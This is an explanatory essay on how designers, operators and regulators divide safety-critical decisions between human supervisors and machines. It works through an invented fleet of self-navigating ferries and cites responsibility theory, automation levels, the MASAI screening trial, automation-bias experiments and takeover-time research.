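# Dividing decisions between human supervisors and machines in safety-critical AI

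## What the boundary is and why it moves

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people or the environment. Examples include cars, aircraft, ships and many medical devices. Automation has done part of the work in these systems for decades, and people do the rest. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, has extended automation to tasks such as recognising a small boat in rain or proposing a diagnosis. The *responsibility boundary* is the line between decisions assigned to the machine and decisions assigned to people in a given system and situation. Designers, operators and regulators all help draw it. If they draw it badly, a decision may be left to nobody, or to someone who is unable to make it.

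In an invented example, a harbour company runs 12 ferries that navigate themselves, and supervisors (people who watch over a machine's decisions and may intervene) monitor them from a centre on shore. Each ferry travels at 6 metres a second and detects obstacles 600 metres away, so it reaches a stationary obstacle 100 seconds after detecting it. One morning a ferry is at its berth in fog, full of passengers and due to leave, and a person or a machine has to decide whether it goes.

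### Four senses of "responsible"

Four people could each name someone different as responsible for that departure without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished these senses, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies four of them to systems that use machine learning: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

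*Role responsibility* means the tasks and duties that go with a position. A supervisor in the invented shore centre might have the task of approving departures in poor visibility. The ferry has a role too, but Porter and colleagues allow a machine only tasks, not moral or legal duties, since it is neither a legal person nor, on their account, a moral agent. Because people assign roles in advance, they can assign them badly, and Porter and colleagues propose some tests: the role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A supervisor told both to keep the timetable and to hold any ferry when the fog looks doubtful has a role that fails the last test.

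*Causal responsibility* is the contribution an actor in fact made to an outcome. An actor need only be *a* cause, and Porter and colleagues suggest a standard legal test for that, which is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. If the ferry leaves and hits a kayak, the fog, the approval, a dirty camera and the kayaker's choice of route may all pass this test. Causal responsibility is therefore a poor guide to blame. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) imagine a database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, some of them mislabelled through ordinary human error, whose curators never meant it for safety-critical use. Engineers train a car's sign recogniser on it, the car misses a stop sign, and there is an accident.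 The curators contributed to the accident, but it is hard to say they deserve much blame. The engineers who chose the data seem more to blame.

*Legal responsibility* means being required by law to pay, comply or be punished for an outcome. In common-law countries the usual route is negligence: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did not contribute to. These claims are consistent because vicarious liability, usually an employer's liability for an employee's negligence, still requires that the employee caused the harm. The invented ferry company could therefore owe damages for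 an employee's careless approval even if nobody in its management did anything wrong.

*Moral responsibility* is deserving blame or praise. Porter and colleagues define it in two steps. An outcome is attributable to a person who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. Machines that act on their own complicate the first step, since perhaps no human had control or foresight at the moment of harm. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is then responsible. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, replies that responsibility traces back to the people who delegated the task, both the user and those who designed and approved the system, even though they later lost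 control and knowledge. If she is right, whoever approved the ferries to leave in fog, perhaps a year earlier, bears part of the moral responsibility for the foggy departure.

### Authority, ability and control

People need authority, ability and control to carry out a duty, but these words are often used interchangeably with "responsibility". *Authority* is the recognised power to make a decision or override one. *Ability* is having the skill, information, time and tools to do so. A person who has both and acts on them exercises *control*, which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, define as enough influence on a situation to keep it developing in the way one prefers. If another force is stronger, the person may still have influence, but not control.

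A sensible division gives nobody authority beyond their ability or duties beyond their authority. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when people have authority without enough ability. Boeing gave the aircraft software that adjusted the stabiliser and expected pilots to manage anything unusual. The pilots had the authority to fly the aircraft, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says that poor transparency and inadequate training left them hesitating or struggling to override the software in an emergency. This contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, according to the paper. A case from outside safety-critical AI shows a lack of authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students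 received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Control can also vanish between one minute and the next. Porter and colleagues work through a fictitious crewless cargo ship whose remote operator sees a collision coming with a crewed vessel. The data link fails before the operator can alter course. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt has built up on its cameras and its software fails to classify the other vessel in time. Several seafarers die. The operator had the role of steering clear and, as Porter and colleagues set up the case, a legal duty to do so, and the missing command was one of the causes. But with the link down the operator could not have sent it, so that omission is not morally the operator's, even if a person in that position might still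 end up absorbing the blame. (Failing to warn the other crew, had a warning been possible, would be a separate omission, and the operator might well answer for that one.)

Maritime regulators have begun to treat the means of carrying out a responsibility as part of that responsibility. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a new code for autonomous ships under which a human master is always responsible for the ship, even when working ashore. Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the more likely danger is a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. His clearest example is the master's duty under international law to help people in danger at sea, which a master in an office can fulfill only if the ship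 has rescue equipment that works with no crew aboard. The code has been in effect since July 2026, but it is not mandatory and leaves legal liability open. As the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes it, the code addresses cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, so it would not cover the hypothetical passenger ferries.

Inagaki and Sheridan disagree with the common maxim that the human must have the final say over automation. They argue that whether the human should have it depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. For example, if a supervisor can cancel a ferry's emergency stop but sees less through the fog than the ferry's radar does, cancelling the stop would help only by luck.

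### Inside a single decision

The question "Who decides?" is still too coarse, because a machine can do some parts of a decision without doing the others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) identified four classes of functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. At the berth, the ferry measures visibility and scans for traffic. It estimates how far ahead it would detect a small boat. It chooses whether to leave or wait, then casts off or stays put.

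The usual vocabulary of human oversight describes what happens between selecting and implementing. With a human *in the loop*, the ferry proposes to leave and stays at the berth until a supervisor approves. With a human *on the loop*, it leaves unless a supervisor vetoes the departure in time. With the human *out of the loop*, it leaves, and people learn of it from the screen or not at all. (Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for a person who has lost track of what is going on. A supervisor can be in the loop on paper and out of it in that sense.)

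These labels apply to individual decisions rather than whole vessels. The ferry at the berth can wait indefinitely for an approval. Once under way, it has 100 seconds before it reaches a stationary obstacle, or 50 if another ferry is coming straight at it at the same speed, and it has to begin its turn well before then. A company could reasonably want a person in the loop for departures in fog but only on the loop, or out of it, for avoiding collisions.

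The labels also don't show who did the sensing and analysis. In all three arrangements the ferry may have done both, so that the supervisor approves or vetoes based on a picture the machine assembled. Nor do the labels show how closely anyone specified the machine's behaviour beforehand. Porter describes machine autonomy as independence from direct human intervention, continuous oversight and explicit instruction. "In the loop" and "on the loop" concern only the first two. A ferry that follows a written visibility limit and a ferry that learned from past voyages when to leave can have identical approval buttons, but it is much harder for the second ferry's supervisor to know what an approval commits the company to.

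### The people around the machine

Before analysing a system for safety, engineers have to decide where it ends. A boundary around the hull of an autonomous ferry, though the obvious choice, leaves out many people who affect safety. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, describes people who stand by to intervene, do tasks the machine can't, interpret its state for others, maintain it, or retrieve it when it breaks down. The paper cites crashes of unmanned aircraft that resulted from maintenance errors, and the death of a British Army officer in Afghanistan who was trying to retrieve a downed aircraft.

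They also include the machine's peers, who in a harbour are the skippers of other boats. Peers need to be able to predict what the machine will do, which can mean forbidding manoeuvres that would be safe in isolation. British drivers keep left even on an empty road for the same reason. A ferry that found ingenious routes through traffic might well be more dangerous than one that took predictable routes.

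As a workable minimum, Alexander and colleagues suggest treating the machine plus one responsible operator as the system. This fits the legal practice of having a single person in charge, and it lets an assessor hold the combination to the same top-level requirements as a crewed equivalent. They recognise that it also leaves one operator as the one person to blame. The cargo-ship case shows the problem, because neither the ship's software nor its remote operator had the job of cleaning salt off the camera lenses. They would prefer to model people and machines as parts of one larger system, each with its own capabilities and constraints, though they concede that engineers have few methods for this and little training in it. The IMO code goes some way in that direction. According to Neves da Luz, a ship's concept of operations should identify how human and software agents share each function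 and which other personnel and systems take part in the control action.

### How the division moves

The boundary's fastest shifts take minutes or less. Suppose fog thickens during a crossing until the invented ferry is outside its *operating domain*, the conditions in which tests have shown the machine fit to decide for itself. The ferry signals a supervisor to take over the machine's decisions, which engineers call a handover. This depends on the machine recognising its own limits, and the EDPS warns designers against assuming that it will. A machine cannot request a handover in response to a hazard it has not detected. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

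A software update can move the boundary overnight. Suppose an update improves the ferries' radar processing and also lowers the visibility at which a ferry must ask permission to leave. On the next foggy morning, the ferry leaves without asking. The supervisor is now out of the loop for that decision, although the job description, rota and screen are unchanged. Neves da Luz says the IMO's planned trial period for its code should test several situations, including updates that change the allocation of tasks.

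Habit moves the boundary more slowly, and no release notes record the change. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, which used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, and observers worried that it had become the decision-maker in practice. Frequent agreement is weak evidence for that, since a good tool and a good officer would agree most of the time anyway. Cases where the tool is wrong are more informative. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS also describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. That is good evidence of deference, though an experiment of this kind cannot show deference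 growing over months of use. In the invented shore centre, the growth would be easy to miss. A supervisor who studied the radar picture before each of the first foggy departures, and found the ferry right every time, approves the later ones at a glance. By spring the ferry is in effect deciding when to leave, although the procedure still requires the supervisor's approval.

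## Listing the decisions and choosing who makes each one

The hypothetical ferry company can notice that its supervisor's approvals are becoming a formality only if it has already decided whose job it is to judge the fog and what information to base that judgment on. It needs an inventory of every decision that affects safety, with each decision broken into parts and each part assigned to a person or a machine.

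### Making the list

The list starts with the decisions made on an ordinary crossing. A person or a machine makes a choice each time the ferry closes its doors, leaves, keeps clear of traffic, comes alongside or lets people off. Decisions to carry on, such as holding speed when rain begins, also count, but they are easy to leave out because nothing visible happens.

Listing the decisions made in degraded and emergency operation takes more imagination. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the surroundings of many autonomous systems are too complex for engineers to find the hazards except scenario by scenario, and that engineers must then ask whether they have enough scenarios. Their scenarios cover difficult but normal conditions such as heavy seas, failures such as a lost data link, and operation outside the domain the designers intended, including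 cases where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. They also suppose that each component fails in turn and ask what follows. For the invented ferries, that exercise would add the decision of when a camera lens has become too dirty to trust, which nobody makes during a normal crossing.

Existing crews also make decisions that no procedure mentions. A deckhand who sees a passenger swaying near the rail may walk over, and if the deckhand's job is removed, nobody makes that decision. To find such decisions, developers have to watch people work, which they seldom do. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 research projects on the safety of AI and robots and found only one that had used a method for studying the wider work system. In that project, researchers observed and interviewed Welsh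 ambulance staff before recommending how the service should use an AI tool.

Each entry then splits into the four functions, from acquiring information to implementing an action, because errors in different functions need different remedies. McDermid and colleagues analyse mistakes in the machine's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. If a ferry mistakes a kayak for a wave, a supervisor with a better camera may help. If it recognises the kayak but passes so close that the ferry's wash capsizes it, a better camera won't help, and somebody has to change the rule about clearance.

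### What speaks for a person and what for a machine

Law or ethics reserves some decisions for people before anyone measures anything. For instance, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), writing about autonomous merchant ships (MASS) in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, report little doubt among lawyers that a ship must have a captain with some control over it.

For other decisions, the natural starting point is each party's *measured competence* at the relevant part of the task, under the relevant conditions. A ferry's radar may detect objects in fog from farther away than any lookout can, yet be worse than a deckhand at telling a swimmer from a seal. Measuring each party alone isn't enough, because a good machine and a good person can make a mediocre pair. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with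 or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Today's models are far stronger, but weakness in the model didn't cause the gap between its score alone and the doctors' score with it.

Too little *time* can rule out a person, however skilled. Rødseth and Wennersberg express the condition for having enough time as T_DL > T_MR. T_DL is the shortest period ahead for which the machine can reliably predict that it won't need help, and T_MR is the longest an operator needs to grasp the situation and take over safely. The operator can do something else while this condition holds. Otherwise, either a person must watch continuously or the machine must be able to finish the job alone. Having enough time makes it possible to give a decision to a person, but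 isn't a reason to prefer one.

A decision's two possible errors often differ in *reversibility*. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of software that screened for eye disease with no specialist checking its readings. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. A specialist can correct a false alarm at the follow-up appointment, but a missed case has no such appointment. Likewise, stopping a ferry at its berth delays it by a few minutes, while sending it out may do much more harm. It makes sense to let either the human or the machine choose the less harmful, recoverable option alone, and to set stricter requirements for the other.

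A person can correct a machine only if they have information that the machine lacks or has misread. Otherwise, requiring their approval adds delay but very little safety.

Greater *severity* of consequences raises the standard of proof for whoever gets the decision, human or machine. People misuse this criterion more often than any other, usually by giving humans more of the decisions as the consequences get graver. If the machine is better at the task, grave consequences are a reason to let it decide without human intervention. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in 2024 that it would at first accept no machine learning in components that require the highest levels of assurance, because engineers lacked experience and mature methods for showing that such components were good enough. That reason could cease to apply as evidence builds up.

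### Three decisions on the ferries

The invented company's entries for three of its decisions might look like this.

| Decision | Acquire information | Analyse | Select | Implement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | Ferry | Ferry | Ferry, within clearances that people set beforehand | Ferry |
| Depart in fog | Ferry; separately, a visibility sensor and radar on shore | Ferry and supervisor, each from its own source | Supervisor, but the ferry can refuse | Ferry |
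| Evacuate passengers | Smoke detectors, cabin cameras, passengers' calls | Supervisor | Supervisor, or a person aboard if the link is down | Someone aboard |

*Avoiding an obstacle* goes to the machine mainly because there is so little time. Rødseth and Wennersberg think, partly on the basis of experiments with car drivers, that an operator ashore very likely needs somewhat less than a minute to take over. A ferry has 50 seconds to react when another comes straight at it. If they are right, that is too little time to depend on a supervisor who was watching one of the other 11 ferries. People still decide a good deal beforehand, including how much room to give a kayak and which manoeuvres other skippers will find predictable.

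The entry also needs a version for degraded equipment. Suppose a radar fault cuts the detection range from 600 metres to 300. At 6 metres a second, the ferry would reach a stationary obstacle 50 seconds after detecting it. It must slow to 3 metres a second to restore the usual 100 seconds. The company can write that rule in advance and let the ferry apply it without a supervisor's approval.

*Departing in fog* is different because the ferry can wait, which gives a supervisor time to think. Approving from the ferry's own picture would add little, so the company gives the supervisor a separate view from instruments on shore, and the ferry leaves only if both agree. Suppose the ferry and the supervisor each wrongly clear one unsafe departure in 10. If their mistakes are independent, they both clear one unsafe departure in 100. If the supervisor relies on the ferry's picture, their mistakes tend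 to coincide, and the figure could be as high as one in 10. The double check also delays more safe departures. If each independently refuses one safe departure in 20, the pair refuses almost one in 10. The company has to accept these delays, or someone will start pressuring the supervisor to approve.

*Evacuating passengers* is the hardest of the three. Fire detection, the alarm and any sprinklers can run without asking anybody. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that a ship has many processes besides navigation, and that fire protection may have to be autonomous for the whole voyage even where steering is not. Putting people into life rafts is harder to decide, because people may die in cold water and a small fire may go out. The decision depends on how frightened the passengers are and whether someone with a walking frame can manage a ladder. A supervisor can judge some of this through a cabin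 camera, so a person decides whether to evacuate. But a fire may also cut the data link, and somebody aboard would then need the authority to decide.

The last column is hard to fill in because a supervisor ashore can order an evacuation but can't open a raft. The company has to either keep a trained person on each ferry or fit equipment and show that passengers can use it unaided. Until it does, nobody is assigned this part of the decision. A single line reading "evacuation: supervisor" could hide this gap.

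### Ready-made schemes

Designers have long wanted a quicker method than going through decisions one at a time. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Such comparisons, now called *Fitts lists*, are a reasonable way to start a discussion, but they go out of date, as the entry on recognising patterns has. A more serious fault is that they compare humans and machines in general, while an allocation depends on the particular machine and supervisor, the conditions they work in and the time available.

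A second family of schemes ranks automation by level. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. At the first, the human does everything; at the fifth, the computer acts if the human approves; at the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto; and at the tenth, it acts as it sees fit and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens improved on this by letting a designer choose a separate level for each of the four functions. A system could then have a high level for acquiring information and a low one for selecting an action, for example. They also asked designers to check these choices against their effects on the people involved, and then against the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

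Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that autonomy comes in levels. They treat a system as either autonomous or not, depending on whether people may stop watching it. For example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous when nothing lies ahead for long enough that the crew needn't watch. Among obstacles, the same autopilot doing the same thing is merely automatic, because an officer has to keep checking that it is safe to leave it on. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that warns the officer in good time, it is autonomous among obstacles too, until the warning sounds.

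This is a useful correction and seems right for steering, but it fits other decisions less well. On this view, only one party is in control at any moment, whereas at the invented berth either the ferry or the supervisor can stop a departure and neither can order one alone.

Carmakers and their regulators use the six levels of J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. In the 2021 edition, Level 0 leaves the driving to the driver, sometimes with warnings or momentary help. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 it drives without supervision in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 it can bring the car to a safe state even if nobody responds, and at Level 5 it can do this wherever a human could drive. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for responsibility,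 because the driver no longer has to watch the road. But the level describes how the maker intends a feature to work, not whether a driver who has stopped watching can take over in time. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out a related gap in SAE's definition of the conditions a system is designed for. If the system can drive right up to the limit of those conditions, the operator has to take over the moment it crosses that limit. To give the operator time, the system must stay within a smaller set of conditions and alert the operator when it reaches the limit of that smaller set.

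EASA's levels come closer to an allocation scheme because they state the person's authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its 2024 concept paper sets out Levels 1A to 3B, and a later conference paper (EASA, 2026) lists a Level 0 below them.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Not specified |
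| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full |
| 2A | Acts, while a person directs and can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them, while a person supervises and can always intervene | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it for safety when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

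EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. If the invented ferries were aircraft, their collision avoidance would be 3A. Departing in fog would be 2A, since a person decides and the machine carries out the decision. The ferry as a whole would still be 3A, because EASA gives each system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and that level stays fixed even while the system performs a lower-level function. EASA says the level determines how much evidence an applicant must produce, and it tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. It also warns them against dividing a system too finely when they classify it. That is sensible for classification, but an inventory of decisions needs the finer division.

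EASA's guidance on the highest level of automation is also unfinished. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the detailed rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) first gave guidance on Level 3, where the person is remote or absent, in a draft released in June for comment until 12 August. EASA had said in 2024 that Levels 1 and 2 do not change existing accountability and that Level 3 would need separate thought. At the September conference, it still suggested that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation.

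### The work that is left over

In *Three laws good* (2018), Cook, Simpson and colleagues at the British defence company BAE Systems argue that taking a task away from a person always changes the rest of that person's job, contrary to what all these schemes assume. Engineers automate the situations they can specify and verify. Verification gets rapidly more expensive as they add combinations of failed parts, so at some point they save money by assigning the remaining combinations to the operator, reasoning that operators used to handle everything anyway. Cook and colleagues call this *residualisation*. The operator ends up with the hardest cases, less practice at the easy ones, a weaker grasp of the situation and fewer colleagues, since the automation was supposed to save staff.

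Cook and colleagues also criticize a calculation that makes this look harmless, in which the human's share of the time in control is taken as their share of the risk. If the machine is in control 99% of the time, for example, the other 1% consists of the moments when the machine can no longer handle the situation, so it can carry more than 1% of the risk. They argue from accidents and design experience and don't measure the effect, so they can't say how large it is, but the mechanism is plausible. After assigning every part in the inventory, the company should therefore collect everything it has given to supervisors and read it as one job. This could reveal a badly designed job, such as one where the supervisor steers a ferry only when the radar has failed, in fog, with passengers aboard.

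*Designing for interdependence* is meant to avoid this from the start. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their co-workers developed a version for robots that they called coactive design. For each part of a task, the designer asks who could do it and then how the other party could help. The helper must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. On the invented ferries, a supervisor is too slow to steer around a rowing boat but knows in the morning that there is a regatta at noon, and can mark that part of the harbour as closed. The ferry can help the supervisor by highlighting the one object on the screen that it can't classify. A scheme that only lists who does what would leave out both kinds of help.

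But each bit of help requires a display, a message or a habit, and any of these can fail. With 12 ferries sending requests to a small team, offers of help could themselves become a burden. Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that a fully autonomous ship is in one respect a simpler idea than a ship that has to cooperate with people, but they expect the fully autonomous ship to be much harder to prove safe.

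### A division tested in a trial

Researchers rarely run a randomized trial to compare a new division of decisions with the one it replaces. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, is an exception. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. So it decided how many radiologists read each scan and helped with the analysis, but at least one radiologist read every scan.

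Single readers could miss cancers, so the investigators set a minimum detection rate. Healthcare in Europe, a trade publication, reports that this was more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about five in the existing programme. According to Sánchez, when the investigators checked the results for the first 80,033 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the control group.

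Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomised 105,934 women, half to each arm, and later excluded 19. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 44.2% fewer readings in the AI-supported group than in the control group, 61,248 against 109,692, or about 1.2 per woman against 2.1. They also found a higher detection rate in the AI-supported group, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no increase in false positives.

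The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because detecting more cancers doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept the new division of work if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just inside that limit.

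The breast cancer screening trial showed that interval cancers did not become much more common when radiologists did 44% less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reports fewer missed cancers with AI support, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), although Gommers and colleagues offer these figures only as description. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm.

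MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the image, so it can't show which change raised detection. The radiologists also saw the software's marks as they worked, which made their judgements less independent. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, divided the same task differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither of them had flagged it. This also did better than ordinary double reading. It keeps the human and machine judgements separate, but it doesn't reduce the amount of original reading.

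The score that sends a scan to a second radiologist also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, compared the version MASAI used with a newer one. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the new version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of those cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. The update made almost no difference for interval cancers. Both versions gave more than half of them a score below 10, so only one radiologist would have read those scans.

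## Checking that the human can do the part assigned

An inventory can clearly assign a decision to a supervisor who has no realistic chance of making it well, but this doesn't make the system safer. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who work on safety-critical systems, rules this out in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. Objective PLT3-1 is that "safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable", where the platform is usually a whole vehicle.

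The Club expects less of the general public than of staff whom a company has selected, trained and certified. It suggests finding the human actions that safety relies on through task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and identifies what each one requires. General data on how reliable, prompt and attentive people are can then help show whether those actions are reasonable to expect. How often a task is repeated also matters. Suppose each of the 12 invented ferries leaves 30 times a day, and a supervisor has to confirm each time that the gangway is clear. With 360 confirmations a day, even one mistake in 1,000 would mean a mistake about every three days.

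The Club sets no acceptable error rate, and it acknowledges that its objectives are based more on theory than on experience of using them. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the particular task.

### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work oneself. She noted that designers who consider people unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which anticipates what Cook and colleagues call residualisation. Operators who rarely take control also lose skill. A company that installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator may then ask the operator to check its work.

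An experiment by Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, shows how badly this last arrangement can work. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed the computer's judgment. Douer and Meyer measured accuracy as sensitivity, the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. When the students had a sensitivity of 1 and the computer had 2.3, together they reached only 2.0, so these students would have done better to copy the computer. In this task, 2.3 corresponds to about 87% correct and 2.0 to about 84%, if the judge favors neither answer.

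People also become less attentive when little happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why British radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours. They had to report when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened a dozen times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. These percentages don't transfer to a ferry supervisor, who has more to look at than a blank dial but may wait days for a real failure. Still, in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) write that people are generally bad at monitoring for long periods, and that a remote operator may find it even harder to get the necessary information in time.

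A supervisor who is paying attention may still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine misses. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists categorized mammograms with suggestions from an AI, which were wrong for 12 of the last 40. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Doctors who have studied AI are susceptible too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on half the cases scored about 73%, while those who received the model's unaltered advice scored 85%.

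Neither experiment proves that doctors trust AI too much overall. Anyone who gives weight to generally good advice will do worse when it is wrong, and the students with the rectangles gave the computer too little weight. But if a supervisor is there to catch the machine's errors, the relevant figure is the supervisor's accuracy when the machine is wrong, because an average over all cases can hide a very poor result on those.

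### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers have timed many drivers taking over from automation, but they have measured to different points in the takeover. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to make a first response, such as pressing the brake or turning the wheel. Steadying the car takes much longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of around 35 seconds before a driver has stable control of the car's sideways position. An assessor who used the time to first response as the time to stable control would underestimate it by a factor of about 13.

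A supervisor on shore has more to do than a driver, who is already in the car and facing the road. The supervisor first has to identify which ferry needs help, then work out where it is, what is around it and what it has already tried. Hawkins and colleagues therefore count the time until the operator can control the system safely, including the time it takes to understand the situation.

Averages also hide the slowest responses, which matter most because a supervisor who responds too late may not avoid an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over without time pressure, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

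The delays can be far longer when an alarm has to pass through several people. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, where the alarm was an automatic system without AI. It alerted an employee on his third day in the job but didn't give the exact location. He had to phone a guard, who had to climb for six minutes to check the attic. The guard went up to the attic of the building next door instead, and the employee couldn't reach his manager. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. Adding up the typical time for each step would have given a much shorter estimate.

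### The ferry's time budget

Suppose one of the invented ferries is travelling at 6 metres a second when it detects a stationary obstacle 600 metres ahead. It needs 75 metres to stop, so it can travel another 525 metres, or 87.5 seconds, before it has to begin stopping. The ferry spends the first 20 seconds trying to identify the object and find a way round it, then alerts a supervisor. The supervisor has 67.5 seconds left to notice the alert, understand the scene, choose an action and send the command.

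In the company's drills, also invented, supervisors take a median of 35 seconds to respond, and the 95th percentile is 80 seconds. More than one response in 20 comes too late, but the supervisor would look like a good safeguard if the company reported only the median, which is about half the time available. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times because it allows for some very slow ones, the proportion of late responses is nearly one in 10. To reduce it to one in 1,000, the company would have to give supervisors about 165 seconds, which means detecting obstacles nearly 1,200 metres away. That estimate assumes that the distribution still holds for times far longer than those in the slowest drills, and it won't if supervisors sometimes leave their desks.

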